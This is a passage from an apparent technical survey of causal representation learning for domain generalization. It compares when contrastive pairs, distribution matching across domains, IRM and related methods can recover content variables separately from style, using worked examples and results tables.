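AnInfoNCE kept more information but classified less accurately. Rusak and colleagues attribute this mainly to how image alterations create pairs. On Causal3DIdent, when they changed the hidden variables directly, both losses gave perfect classification, and AnInfoNCE raised the R² for the hidden variables from 0.24 to 0.94. With standard image alterations, AnInfoNCE raised R² from 0.51 to 0.65 but lowered classification accuracy from 100% to 84%. They found that such alterations can give hidden variables a distribution with two separate peaks, which the formula above does not allow.

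For domain generalization, losing style is an advantage, so AnInfoNCE is designed to recover more than this problem requires. The failure of InfoNCE is more relevant because it suggests that, when matches are approximate, the loss keeps the features that vary least within pairs, whether or not they are causal. If two matched X-rays differ more in the extent of the disease than in brightness, the loss is more likely to discard information about the disease. This is an inference from the simulations, because Rusak and colleagues did not study matching across domains.

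### What mismatched pairs recover

Cai and colleagues study images paired with captions that systematically omit or misstate part of what the image shows. In one large video dataset they cite, more than half of the clips did not match their captions. They distinguish *selection bias*, where a caption omits a variable, from *perturbation bias*, where it may misstate a variable's value.

In their example, an image shows a large black cat, and the caption describes a red cat, omitting the size and getting the colour wrong. Image and caption therefore agree only on the shape. Cai and colleagues prove that a representation minimizing the alignment-and-entropy objective depends only on the variables that neither bias affects, whatever the causal relations among the variables. It also recovers those variables in the local sense described above. If captions get the colour wrong at random, the representation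 therefore stops depending on colour, which helps when colour is spurious but hurts when it determines the label.

Under the theorem, the encoder excludes a variable even if captions rarely get it wrong, provided that it has only as many outputs as there are unaffected variables. In practice, both the error frequency and the number of outputs should matter. Suppose pairs always share slant, but 3% of them have independently drawn stroke widths. An output that encodes width uniformly between 0 and 1 then adds an expected squared distance of 0.03 × 1/6 = 0.005. With a single output, encoding slant gives a lower loss than encoding width, but only by 0.005, which an optimizer could easily miss. With two outputs, leaving out width raises the loss by far more than 0.005, because the entropy term puts no limit on the penalty for an empty output. Encoding width would add only 0.17 even if every pair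 had unrelated widths.

The matching function Ω has the same role as the captions, because its pairs define the content. With perfect matches, content is everything that all photographs of one object share, including the causal features but also any smudge that appears in every photograph. Recovering this content up to an invertible function is compatible with Proposition 2.

Examples paired at random within a class share nothing systematic except the class. A representation that is equal for all such pairs must be constant within each class, so the recovered block can contain at most class information. The theorem assumes continuous content, so this conclusion is an inference and does not follow from the theorem. With discrete content, no representation can satisfy both terms of the objective at once.

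The best compromise can closely resemble a class label. With ten equally common digits and one output, an encoder could give each digit its own interval of length 0.1 and spread that digit's images evenly within it. The outputs are then uniform, and the expected squared distance within pairs is 0.1²/6, about 0.0017. The order within each interval could reflect stroke width or the size of a smudge. Both orders give the same loss if random partners are no more alike in stroke width than in smudge size.

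A poor Ω therefore shrinks the recovered block from everything the object determines towards the class alone. It can also cause a different block to be recovered. In the earlier example where MatchDG matched inputs by x1, the members of each pair shared x1 but had different causal features. By the logic of the theorem, x1 is then the content, so a better contrastive loss would only recover this wrong feature more accurately.

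Recent work still applies the theorem to pairs that share only a class. *Boundary Embedding Shaping with Adaptive Contrastive Learning for Graph Structural Disentanglement* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2026) uses it to justify a method for classifying the nodes of a graph, such as linked Wikipedia articles. The positive pairs are nodes with the same label, and the paper assumes that paired nodes have identical values of every hidden variable that determines the label.

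The analysis assumes that the causal variables are continuous and that examples with the same label have identical values of them. These assumptions conflict. If the label depends on a continuous quantity, such as how much an article discusses computer security, two articles with the same label will almost never have exactly the same value. The method improved the accuracy of a standard graph network by 3.3% on average, but this doesn't show that it recovered the causal variables, because a representation containing only the class could classify just as well.

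## Recovery without pairs, from differences between domains

Measuring a single cell usually destroys it, so biologists can't pair the measurement with one of the same cell from another instrument. Single-cell data are the main motivation for *Unpaired Multi-Domain Causal Representation Learning* (2023), which studies when the hidden causes shared across domains can be recovered without knowing which samples correspond.

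Without pairs, the learner has to compare whole distributions. It divides the representation into a content part, whose distribution must be the same in every domain, and a style part, whose distribution may vary. The two parts together must determine the input, so the encoder can't discard information. This is marginal invariance applied only to the content part. *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* (2026), a tutorial, calls this kind of alignment distributional rather than sample by sample.

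### A linear Gaussian example

Suppose a single content variable c is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1 in every domain. The style s consists of two variables, camera angle and brightness, which are independent of c and of each other. Both have variance 1 everywhere, but their means, m_e, depend on the domain e. If the input is an invertible linear function of these three variables, every linear feature of the input has the form

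φ = a·c + b·s.

In domain e, φ is normal with mean b·m_e and variance a² + ‖b‖². Only the mean depends on the domain, so φ passes the test exactly when b·(m_e − m_1) = 0 for every e, meaning that the style weights b are orthogonal to every difference in style means.

Suppose the style variables, angle and brightness, have means (0, 0) in the first domain and (1, 2) in the second. The feature c + 2·angle − brightness has mean 0 and variance 6 in both, so it passes even though it contains a lot of style. In a third domain with style means (0, 1), its mean is −1, so it fails and only multiples of c pass.

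With d style variables, the differences in means have to span d directions. E domains give E − 1 differences, so the learner needs at least d + 1 domains. Having that many domains does not guarantee that the differences span all d directions. For example, ten domains whose style means lie on one line rule out no more features than two of them do.

Recovery from matched pairs requires less. As in Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen's guarantee for logistic regression, d suitable pairs are enough. Both photographs in a pair can come from the same domain.

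### When the content shifts too

Suppose there is one style variable, s, whose mean rises from 1 in the first domain to 2 in the second, while the mean of c falls from 0 to −1. The test rejects c because its distribution has changed. It accepts c + s, which has mean 1 in both domains. The same cancellation made x1 look invariant in the earlier two-dimensional example.

Adding more domains doesn't recover the content. With d style variables and one content variable, a linear feature has d + 1 weights, and d + 2 domains with sufficiently varied means rule out every choice of weights except zero, which leaves the learner with a constant. If the means of c and s always move by equal amounts in opposite directions, c + s keeps the same mean in any number of domains.

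### The domain-variability assumption

For nonlinear representations, the usual way to require that styles differ enough between domains is the *domain-variability assumption*. It applies to any set of hidden values that has positive probability in every domain. If content alone does not determine whether an input's hidden values are in the set, the set must have different probabilities in at least two domains. These domains can vary from set to set.

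The set of digits with thick strokes depends only on content, so its probability may be the same in every domain. The set of digits with thick strokes at angles above 30° also depends on style, so its probability must differ between at least two domains.

The assumption prevents the content part from depending on style. If that part did, some range of its outputs would correspond to a set of hidden values that content alone does not determine. Two domains would then produce outputs in that range with different probabilities, so the output distributions would not match.

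Taken literally, though, the assumption is too strong. Suppose the angle is normal with variance 1 and has mean 0 in one domain and 1 in the other. An angle between −0.5 and 1.5 then has the same probability, 62%, in both. No finite number of domains with continuous styles can satisfy the assumption for every set, because by Lyapunov's convexity theorem, any finite number of continuous distributions have a set whose probability is one half under all of them. The assumption therefore has to be read as applying only to sets that a permitted encoder could produce.

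### Content and style from unaligned domains

*Content-Style Learning from Unaligned Domains* (Shrestha and Fu, 2024) uses this assumption to derive a guarantee for nonlinear data. In its model, an input from domain n is x = g(c, s⁽ⁿ⁾), where g is smooth and invertible. The content c has the same distribution in every domain, the style s⁽ⁿ⁾ has a separate distribution in each, and content and style are independent. Content variables may depend on one another, and so may style variables.

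The learner looks for an invertible encoder with a content part f_C and a style part f_S, such that

- f_C has the same distribution in every domain, and
- f_C and f_S are independent within each domain.

The theorem states that if the domain-variability assumption holds and the learner knows the numbers of content and style variables, every smooth solution block-identifies both content and style. According to Shrestha and Fu, two domains can be enough. They say earlier nonlinear results required at least 2d + 1 domains for d style variables, as well as independence among all the hidden variables within each domain.

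An example shows how much the variability assumption contributes. Let the content be slant and stroke width, which are independent standard normal variables, and let the style be brightness. Suppose the encoder outputs brightness as its style part and the point (slant, width), rotated by an angle proportional to brightness, as its content part.

Rotation leaves a standard normal distribution in the plane unchanged, so the content part has the same distribution at every brightness. It is therefore statistically independent of brightness and has the same distribution in every domain. The encoder is also smooth and invertible, so it meets every requirement of the learning criterion even though its content part changes when the brightness changes.

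This encoder works for any number of domains, so the variability assumption must fail here even when restricted to the sets that permitted encoders produce. The content variables don't have to be normal either, because an encoder can first transform two or more continuous ones into independent normal variables and then rotate those. The theorem therefore gives less assurance than "two domains are enough" suggests.

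One matched pair at two brightness levels would reveal the rotation, because the content outputs would differ. Labels can also help if they depend on slant. A classifier can't recover the slant from the rotated outputs without knowing the brightness, so the prediction loss would penalize this encoder.

*Domain Transfer Becomes Identifiable via a Single Alignment* (2026) discusses the same difficulty for maps that translate one domain into another. It describes a remedy from other work by Shrestha and Fu, which is to match many conditional distributions, such as one per class, instead of only the overall distributions. Suppose there are three content variables and two classes, and each class is normally distributed around its own centre with equal variance in every direction. Rotating the content around the line through the two centres changes neither distribution. A third class centred off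 that line rules out these rotations. However, every sample needs a class label or similar information.

### When the number of content variables is unknown

If the encoder has more outputs than there are hidden variables, it can put the whole input into the style part and make the content part constant, which meets both requirements.

Shrestha and Fu prevent this by minimizing the number of nonzero style outputs. Storing content in the style part then uses outputs that the encoder could otherwise leave at zero. They prove that the guarantee still holds if both parts have at least as many outputs as true variables and the density of the hidden variables is positive and finite everywhere. The proof still relies on the variability assumption, so the rotation problem remains.

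In practice, the method uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator produces images and a discriminator for each domain is trained to distinguish them from real ones. The generator combines content drawn from the same distribution in every domain with style drawn from a different distribution in each. An ℓ1 penalty on the style variables replaces the count of nonzero outputs.

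Shrestha and Fu tested their method on animal faces from three domains (cats, dogs and wild animals) and on human faces, using a network with 384 content variables and 128 style variables. On the animals, its images were about as realistic as those of I-GAN, an earlier content-and-style method, with a Fréchet inception distance of 6.19 against 6.28 (lower is better). Its styles were far more varied, with a diversity score of 0.50 against 0.16. When they removed the sparsity penalty, changing the content barely changed the pose, which suggests that the style variables were controlling the pose instead.

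These scores measure how realistic and varied the images are, not whether the network has recovered the true variables. In this theory, content is whatever has a fixed distribution across domains, which may have little to do with the label. Here the content was the animal's pose, and breed was part of the style, so a breed classifier would need the style information that domain generalization normally tries to remove.

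### Differential independence

In many images, style depends on content. For example, an object's shape affects how light falls on it. *Content-Style Identification via Differential Independence* (Timilsina, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaces statistical independence with the geometric condition that a small change in content and a small change in style move the input in orthogonal directions.

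For example, suppose an image has two pixels, x = (c + s, c − s). Increasing c moves the image in the direction (1, 1), and increasing s moves it in the direction (1, −1). These directions are orthogonal, although both variables affect both pixels. They stay orthogonal even if large values of s mostly occur with large values of c, because the condition concerns how the image responds to a change in each variable, not how often their values occur together.

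The earlier example with x1 = x_c + α and x2 = α does not meet the condition, because content moves the input along (1, 0) and style moves it along (1, 1), and these directions are 45° apart. The condition also depends on the units of measurement. Doubling the first pixel's value in the two-pixel image would change the directions to (2, 1) and (2, −1), which are not orthogonal.

The learner fits an invertible generator that reproduces the distribution of the data in each domain and whose content and style directions are orthogonal. Timilsina and colleagues prove two results about it:

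- The domain-variability assumption is enough to recover the content up to an invertible function.
- If the true content and style directions are also orthogonal, and every style variable has its own effect on the input, the learner recovers the style too.

In theory, when the true directions are only roughly orthogonal, content recovery is unaffected, but some content can leak into the learned style. The bound on this leakage grows as the directions get further from orthogonal and as content affects the input more strongly.

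The rotating encoder suggests that orthogonality can help even when only content needs to be recovered. Suppose slant, width and brightness each control a separate pixel. In the generator that corresponds to this encoder, changing the brightness also rotates the first two pixels, which are the ones that content moves. The orthogonality constraint excludes this generator and so protects the content, at least in this example.

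Computing all these directions for a large image would take a lot of computation, so Timilsina and colleagues estimate the overlap with random probes. They tested the method on images of digits from two domains. Both domains contained the same digits, but digit colour varied in one and background colour in the other, and both colours depended on the digit. Their network could change the digit while keeping the style fixed. Without the orthogonality penalty it could not do this consistently, and neither could Shrestha and Fu's network, which is based on independence.

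They also translated faces from one domain to another:

| Method | Animal faces, FID | Animal faces, diversity | Human faces, FID | Human faces, diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarGANv2, built for translation | 15.0 | 0.358 | 14.3 | 0.315 |
| Content and style independent | 10.5 | 0.411 | 24.6 | 0.283 |
| Differential independence | 7.1 | 0.439 | 12.9 | 0.311 |

Differential independence gave the most realistic images on both datasets. Another content-and-style method in the comparison tended to keep the shape of a cat's ears when it turned the cat into a dog. A realism score could miss this mixing of content and style. Neither these experiments nor those of Shrestha and Fu tested classification in an unseen domain.

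### How many domains IRM needs

Learners for domain generalization usually have labels, but Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) show in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* that the IRM condition still requires d + 1 domains in the linear case. The condition is that one classifier must be optimal in every domain.

In one model, the label y is 1 or −1, with the same probabilities in every domain. Given the label, content is normal with mean y·μ_c, and d style variables are normal with mean y·μ_e and variance σ_e², where μ_e and σ_e² depend on the domain. The learner has unlimited data from each of E domains. If the input is a linear function of content and style, the best classifier based on content alone minimizes the IRM objective if and only if E > d, apart from degenerate cases.

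With two style variables and two domains, a style feature can satisfy the IRM condition. Suppose that, given y = 1, the style variables have mean μ_e = (1, 0) and variance 1 in the first domain, and mean (0, 2) and variance 2 in the second. The feature (s_1 + s_2)/√2 then has mean 0.71 in the first domain and 1.41 in the second. The best classifier weight on this feature is twice its mean divided by its variance, which is 1.41 in both domains, so the feature satisfies the IRM condition.

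If the classes are equally common, this style feature gives 76% accuracy in the first domain and 84% in the second. A single content variable with mean 0.5·y and variance 1 gives only 69%. Minimizing the IRM objective therefore selects style over content. In test domains where the style means change sign, the style classifier's accuracy falls to 24% and 16%.

The construction works in general because each domain imposes one condition on the direction of a style feature, and with d or fewer domains, at least one direction meets every condition. With 100 style variables and five domains, an IRM solution can retain 96 independent style directions. Rosenfeld and colleagues derive similar failures for several alternatives to IRM, including penalties on differences in loss between domains.

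Nonlinear representations are harder to constrain. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct one that outputs only content when the style is close to a training domain's mean, and both content and style otherwise. With 100 style variables of variance 1, it can agree with the ideal predictor on all but about four in a million training inputs, so the IRM penalty is tiny. If a new domain's style mean is far from all the training means, the representation behaves like one learned by ERM on almost every input. If that domain also reverses the style correlations strongly enough, nearly all predictions are wrong.

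The representation x1 − max(x2, 0.9), from the discussion of perfect matches, failed in the same way. In conditions that training does not cover, domain labels constrain a flexible network no better than pairs do.

Even with enough training domains, which ones are chosen can also matter. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* gives an example in which almost any two training domains have the same invariant predictors as the whole family of domains. One of these predictors uses only a feature x1, and another uses only x2. If all the training domains come from one side of the family, the x2 predictor has the lower loss in each of them, so IRM selects it. Its worst-case loss over the whole family is 0.5, no better than always predicting zero.

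### Getting by with logarithmically many domains

Far fewer domains can be enough if more than the mean of the style variables changes between them. In *Iterative Feature Matching*, Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2021) let the covariance of the style variables change randomly between domains, as well as their means. They keep the input a linear function of the hidden variables and assume that each class has the same content distribution in every domain.

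In each round, their algorithm takes a new group of domains and keeps only the largest set of feature directions whose covariances within each class match across the group. It stops when the number of remaining directions equals the number of content variables, which the learner must know in advance. It then trains a classifier on those directions.

Counting equations shows why this can work with few domains. With 1,000 style variables, a projection that keeps 500 style directions has 500,000 entries. The projected features have the same covariance in two domains only if 125,250 numbers match. Four comparisons impose more conditions than the projection has entries, so a match is unlikely if the covariances are random. A single style direction is much harder to eliminate, because it has 1,000 entries and each comparison imposes only one condition.

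The algorithm avoids this difficulty by removing many directions at once. Fewer than 500 style directions should remain after the first round, fewer than 250 after the second, and so on for about ten rounds. Each round requires new domains because the earlier projections have already been fitted to the old ones.

Chen and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the number of style variables. They also describe the total number of domains as logarithmic, leaving out some factors. Their proof allows the number of domains per round to grow logarithmically too, so the total may be closer to the square of the logarithm. That is still far fewer than the 1,001 domains IRM would need for 1,000 style variables.

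The variation in covariance does not prevent the other methods from failing. When there are no more domains than style variables, in some cases any linear classifier that is accurate enough on the training domains does no better than chance when the style means change sign. IRM can still accept a feature based on style alone. Chen and colleagues mention an algorithm that needs only a constant number of domains, but call it extremely brittle because it depends on the exact form of the model.

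They tested the method on simulated data with three content and 32 style variables, using between 3 and 15 domains. It had the highest test accuracy for a given number of domains. CORAL, which matches covariances and trains the classifier at the same time, also needed far fewer domains than ERM and IRM.

On digits with an added row of noise pixels, they tested variants of CORAL instead of the unsupervised matching stage, which they expected to miss features that predict the label. Matching features at several layers of the network worked better than matching only the last layer, but mainly when the layers got progressively narrower. This fits the theory but doesn't show that the proof extends to nonlinear networks.

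### Weaker forms of invariance

Ahuja, Mansouri and Wang (2023), in *Multi-Domain Causal Representation Learning via Weak Distributional Invariances*, study what can be learned from unlabelled data when only some property of the content stays fixed across domains. They train an autoencoder and require selected components of its representation to keep that property fixed. Their main results assume that the input is a polynomial function of the hidden variables. Under this assumption, reconstruction alone recovers those variables up to an invertible linear transformation and a constant shift, and the invariance requirement then separates stable variables from unstable ones.

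In the simplest case, each new domain changes the noise in one unstable variable, and every unstable variable changes at least once. Requiring each selected output to have the same distribution in every domain then removes all the unstable variables from those outputs. This takes at least one more domain than there are unstable variables, as in the linear Gaussian example.

If each domain changes a random pair of variables instead, a sufficient number of domains for success with probability 1 − δ is about

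d · log(d/δ) / log(1/(1 − 1/(2d))),

where d now counts all the hidden variables and δ is the probability of failure. For ten variables and a 5% chance of failure, the formula gives just over 1,000 domains.

An even weaker condition is that each stable variable has the same minimum and maximum in every domain. Crossed sevens may then be common in one office and rare in another, as long as both offices produce the full range of shapes. But the number of domains required grows as 2^(d+1), reaching 2,048 for ten variables, because the proof requires a suitable pair of domains for every combination of positive and negative weights. Ahuja and colleagues reduce the number of domains to d under additional assumptions about the shape of the range.

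These numbers are sufficient in the worst case, and the experiments needed far fewer. Ahuja and colleagues used linear predictors to measure how much the selected outputs revealed about the stable and unstable variables:

| Data | Stable / unstable, 2 domains | Stable / unstable, 16 domains |
|---|---|---|
| Linear mixture | R² 0.33 / 0.46 | R² 0.97 / 0.04 |
| Polynomial mixture | R² 0.58 / 0.07 | R² 0.95 / 0.01 |
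| Images of balls | R² 0.73 / 0.35 | R² 0.82 / 0.20 |
| Coloured digits | accuracy 73% / R² 0.73 | accuracy 74% / R² 0.28 |

For the coloured digits, the stable score is accuracy in recognizing the digit, and the unstable score is R² for colour. More domains removed much of the colour but hardly improved recognition. The linear mixture had 32 hidden variables, for which 2^(d+1) is about 8.6 billion, yet 16 domains gave nearly complete separation. The low unstable scores don't rule out style information that a nonlinear predictor could find, especially on images.

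### Comparing the requirements

The theorems give very different numbers of domains because they allow different kinds of variation:

| Setting | What stays fixed | Domains |
|---|---|---|
| Linear Gaussian example, style means vary | Distribution of content | d + 1 |
| IRM, linear (Rosenfeld and colleagues) | Relation between content and label | d + 1 |
| Iterative feature matching (Chen and colleagues) | Distribution of content within each class | Roughly log d, up to further logarithmic factors |
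| Earlier nonlinear results, as described by Shrestha and Fu | Distribution of content | 2d + 1 |
| Distribution matching (Shrestha and Fu) | Distribution of content | 2, if domain variability holds |
| Random changes to pairs of variables (Ahuja and colleagues) | Distribution of each stable variable | About 1,000 for ten hidden variables |
| Fixed ranges (Ahuja and colleagues) | Minimum and maximum of each stable variable | Order of 2^(d+1), or d with more structure |

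In the first five rows, d is the number of style variables, and in the last it is the number of all hidden variables. Of the results in the table, only the IRM result includes a proof that the method fails with fewer domains. Shrestha and Fu say that the necessary conditions for recovering content and style are not fully understood.

Simulations in *Partial Identifiability for Domain Adaptation* (2023) suggest that recovery improves gradually as domains are added. Scores were already decent with five domains and peaked at nine. A theorem in *A General Representation-Based Approach to Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (2026) shows that the label's hidden causes can be separated from its hidden effects with the help of unlabelled data from the target domain, assuming a "sufficiently large number" of source domains.

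### Fixed content and varied style

Object matching was designed to avoid assuming that the content distribution stays fixed. We cannot tell by comparing distributions whether the digits or the cameras have changed. Class-conditional matching has the same problem in Proposition 3 of Mahajan and colleagues.

Small violations may do little harm. In the linear example with one style variable, suppose the content mean rises by 0.1 between two domains while the style mean rises by 1. The feature that passes is c − 0.1·s, which is close to the content. But if a new domain moves the style mean by another 20 units, the feature's mean moves by 2, which is two standard deviations of the content. The harm depends on how far content shifts relative to style in training, and on how far style shifts afterwards.

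Requiring only the range of the content to stay the same across domains allows the frequencies of its values to change, but it doesn't always help. In the two-dimensional counterexample, x_c runs from −2 to 3 in the first domain and from −3 to 2 in the second, while x1 runs from −1 to 4 in both, so a learner that compares ranges would also choose x1.

Another approach is to hold the relation between content and label fixed, as IRM does. *Latent Covariate Shift* (2022) does this for domain adaptation, using changes in the hidden variables across domains to identify content for which P(Y | content) stays the same. This again requires enough domains, and the paper acknowledges that real applications may not have them.

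Collecting more domains can also make it less plausible that the content distribution is the same in every domain. Adding hospitals increases the variety of scanners and lighting, which helps identify which features are style, but the new hospitals may also treat older patients or more advanced disease. Researchers could select patients so that age and diagnosis have the same distribution at every hospital. This would correct only for recorded differences, and the severity of disease visible in an X-ray may not have been recorded.
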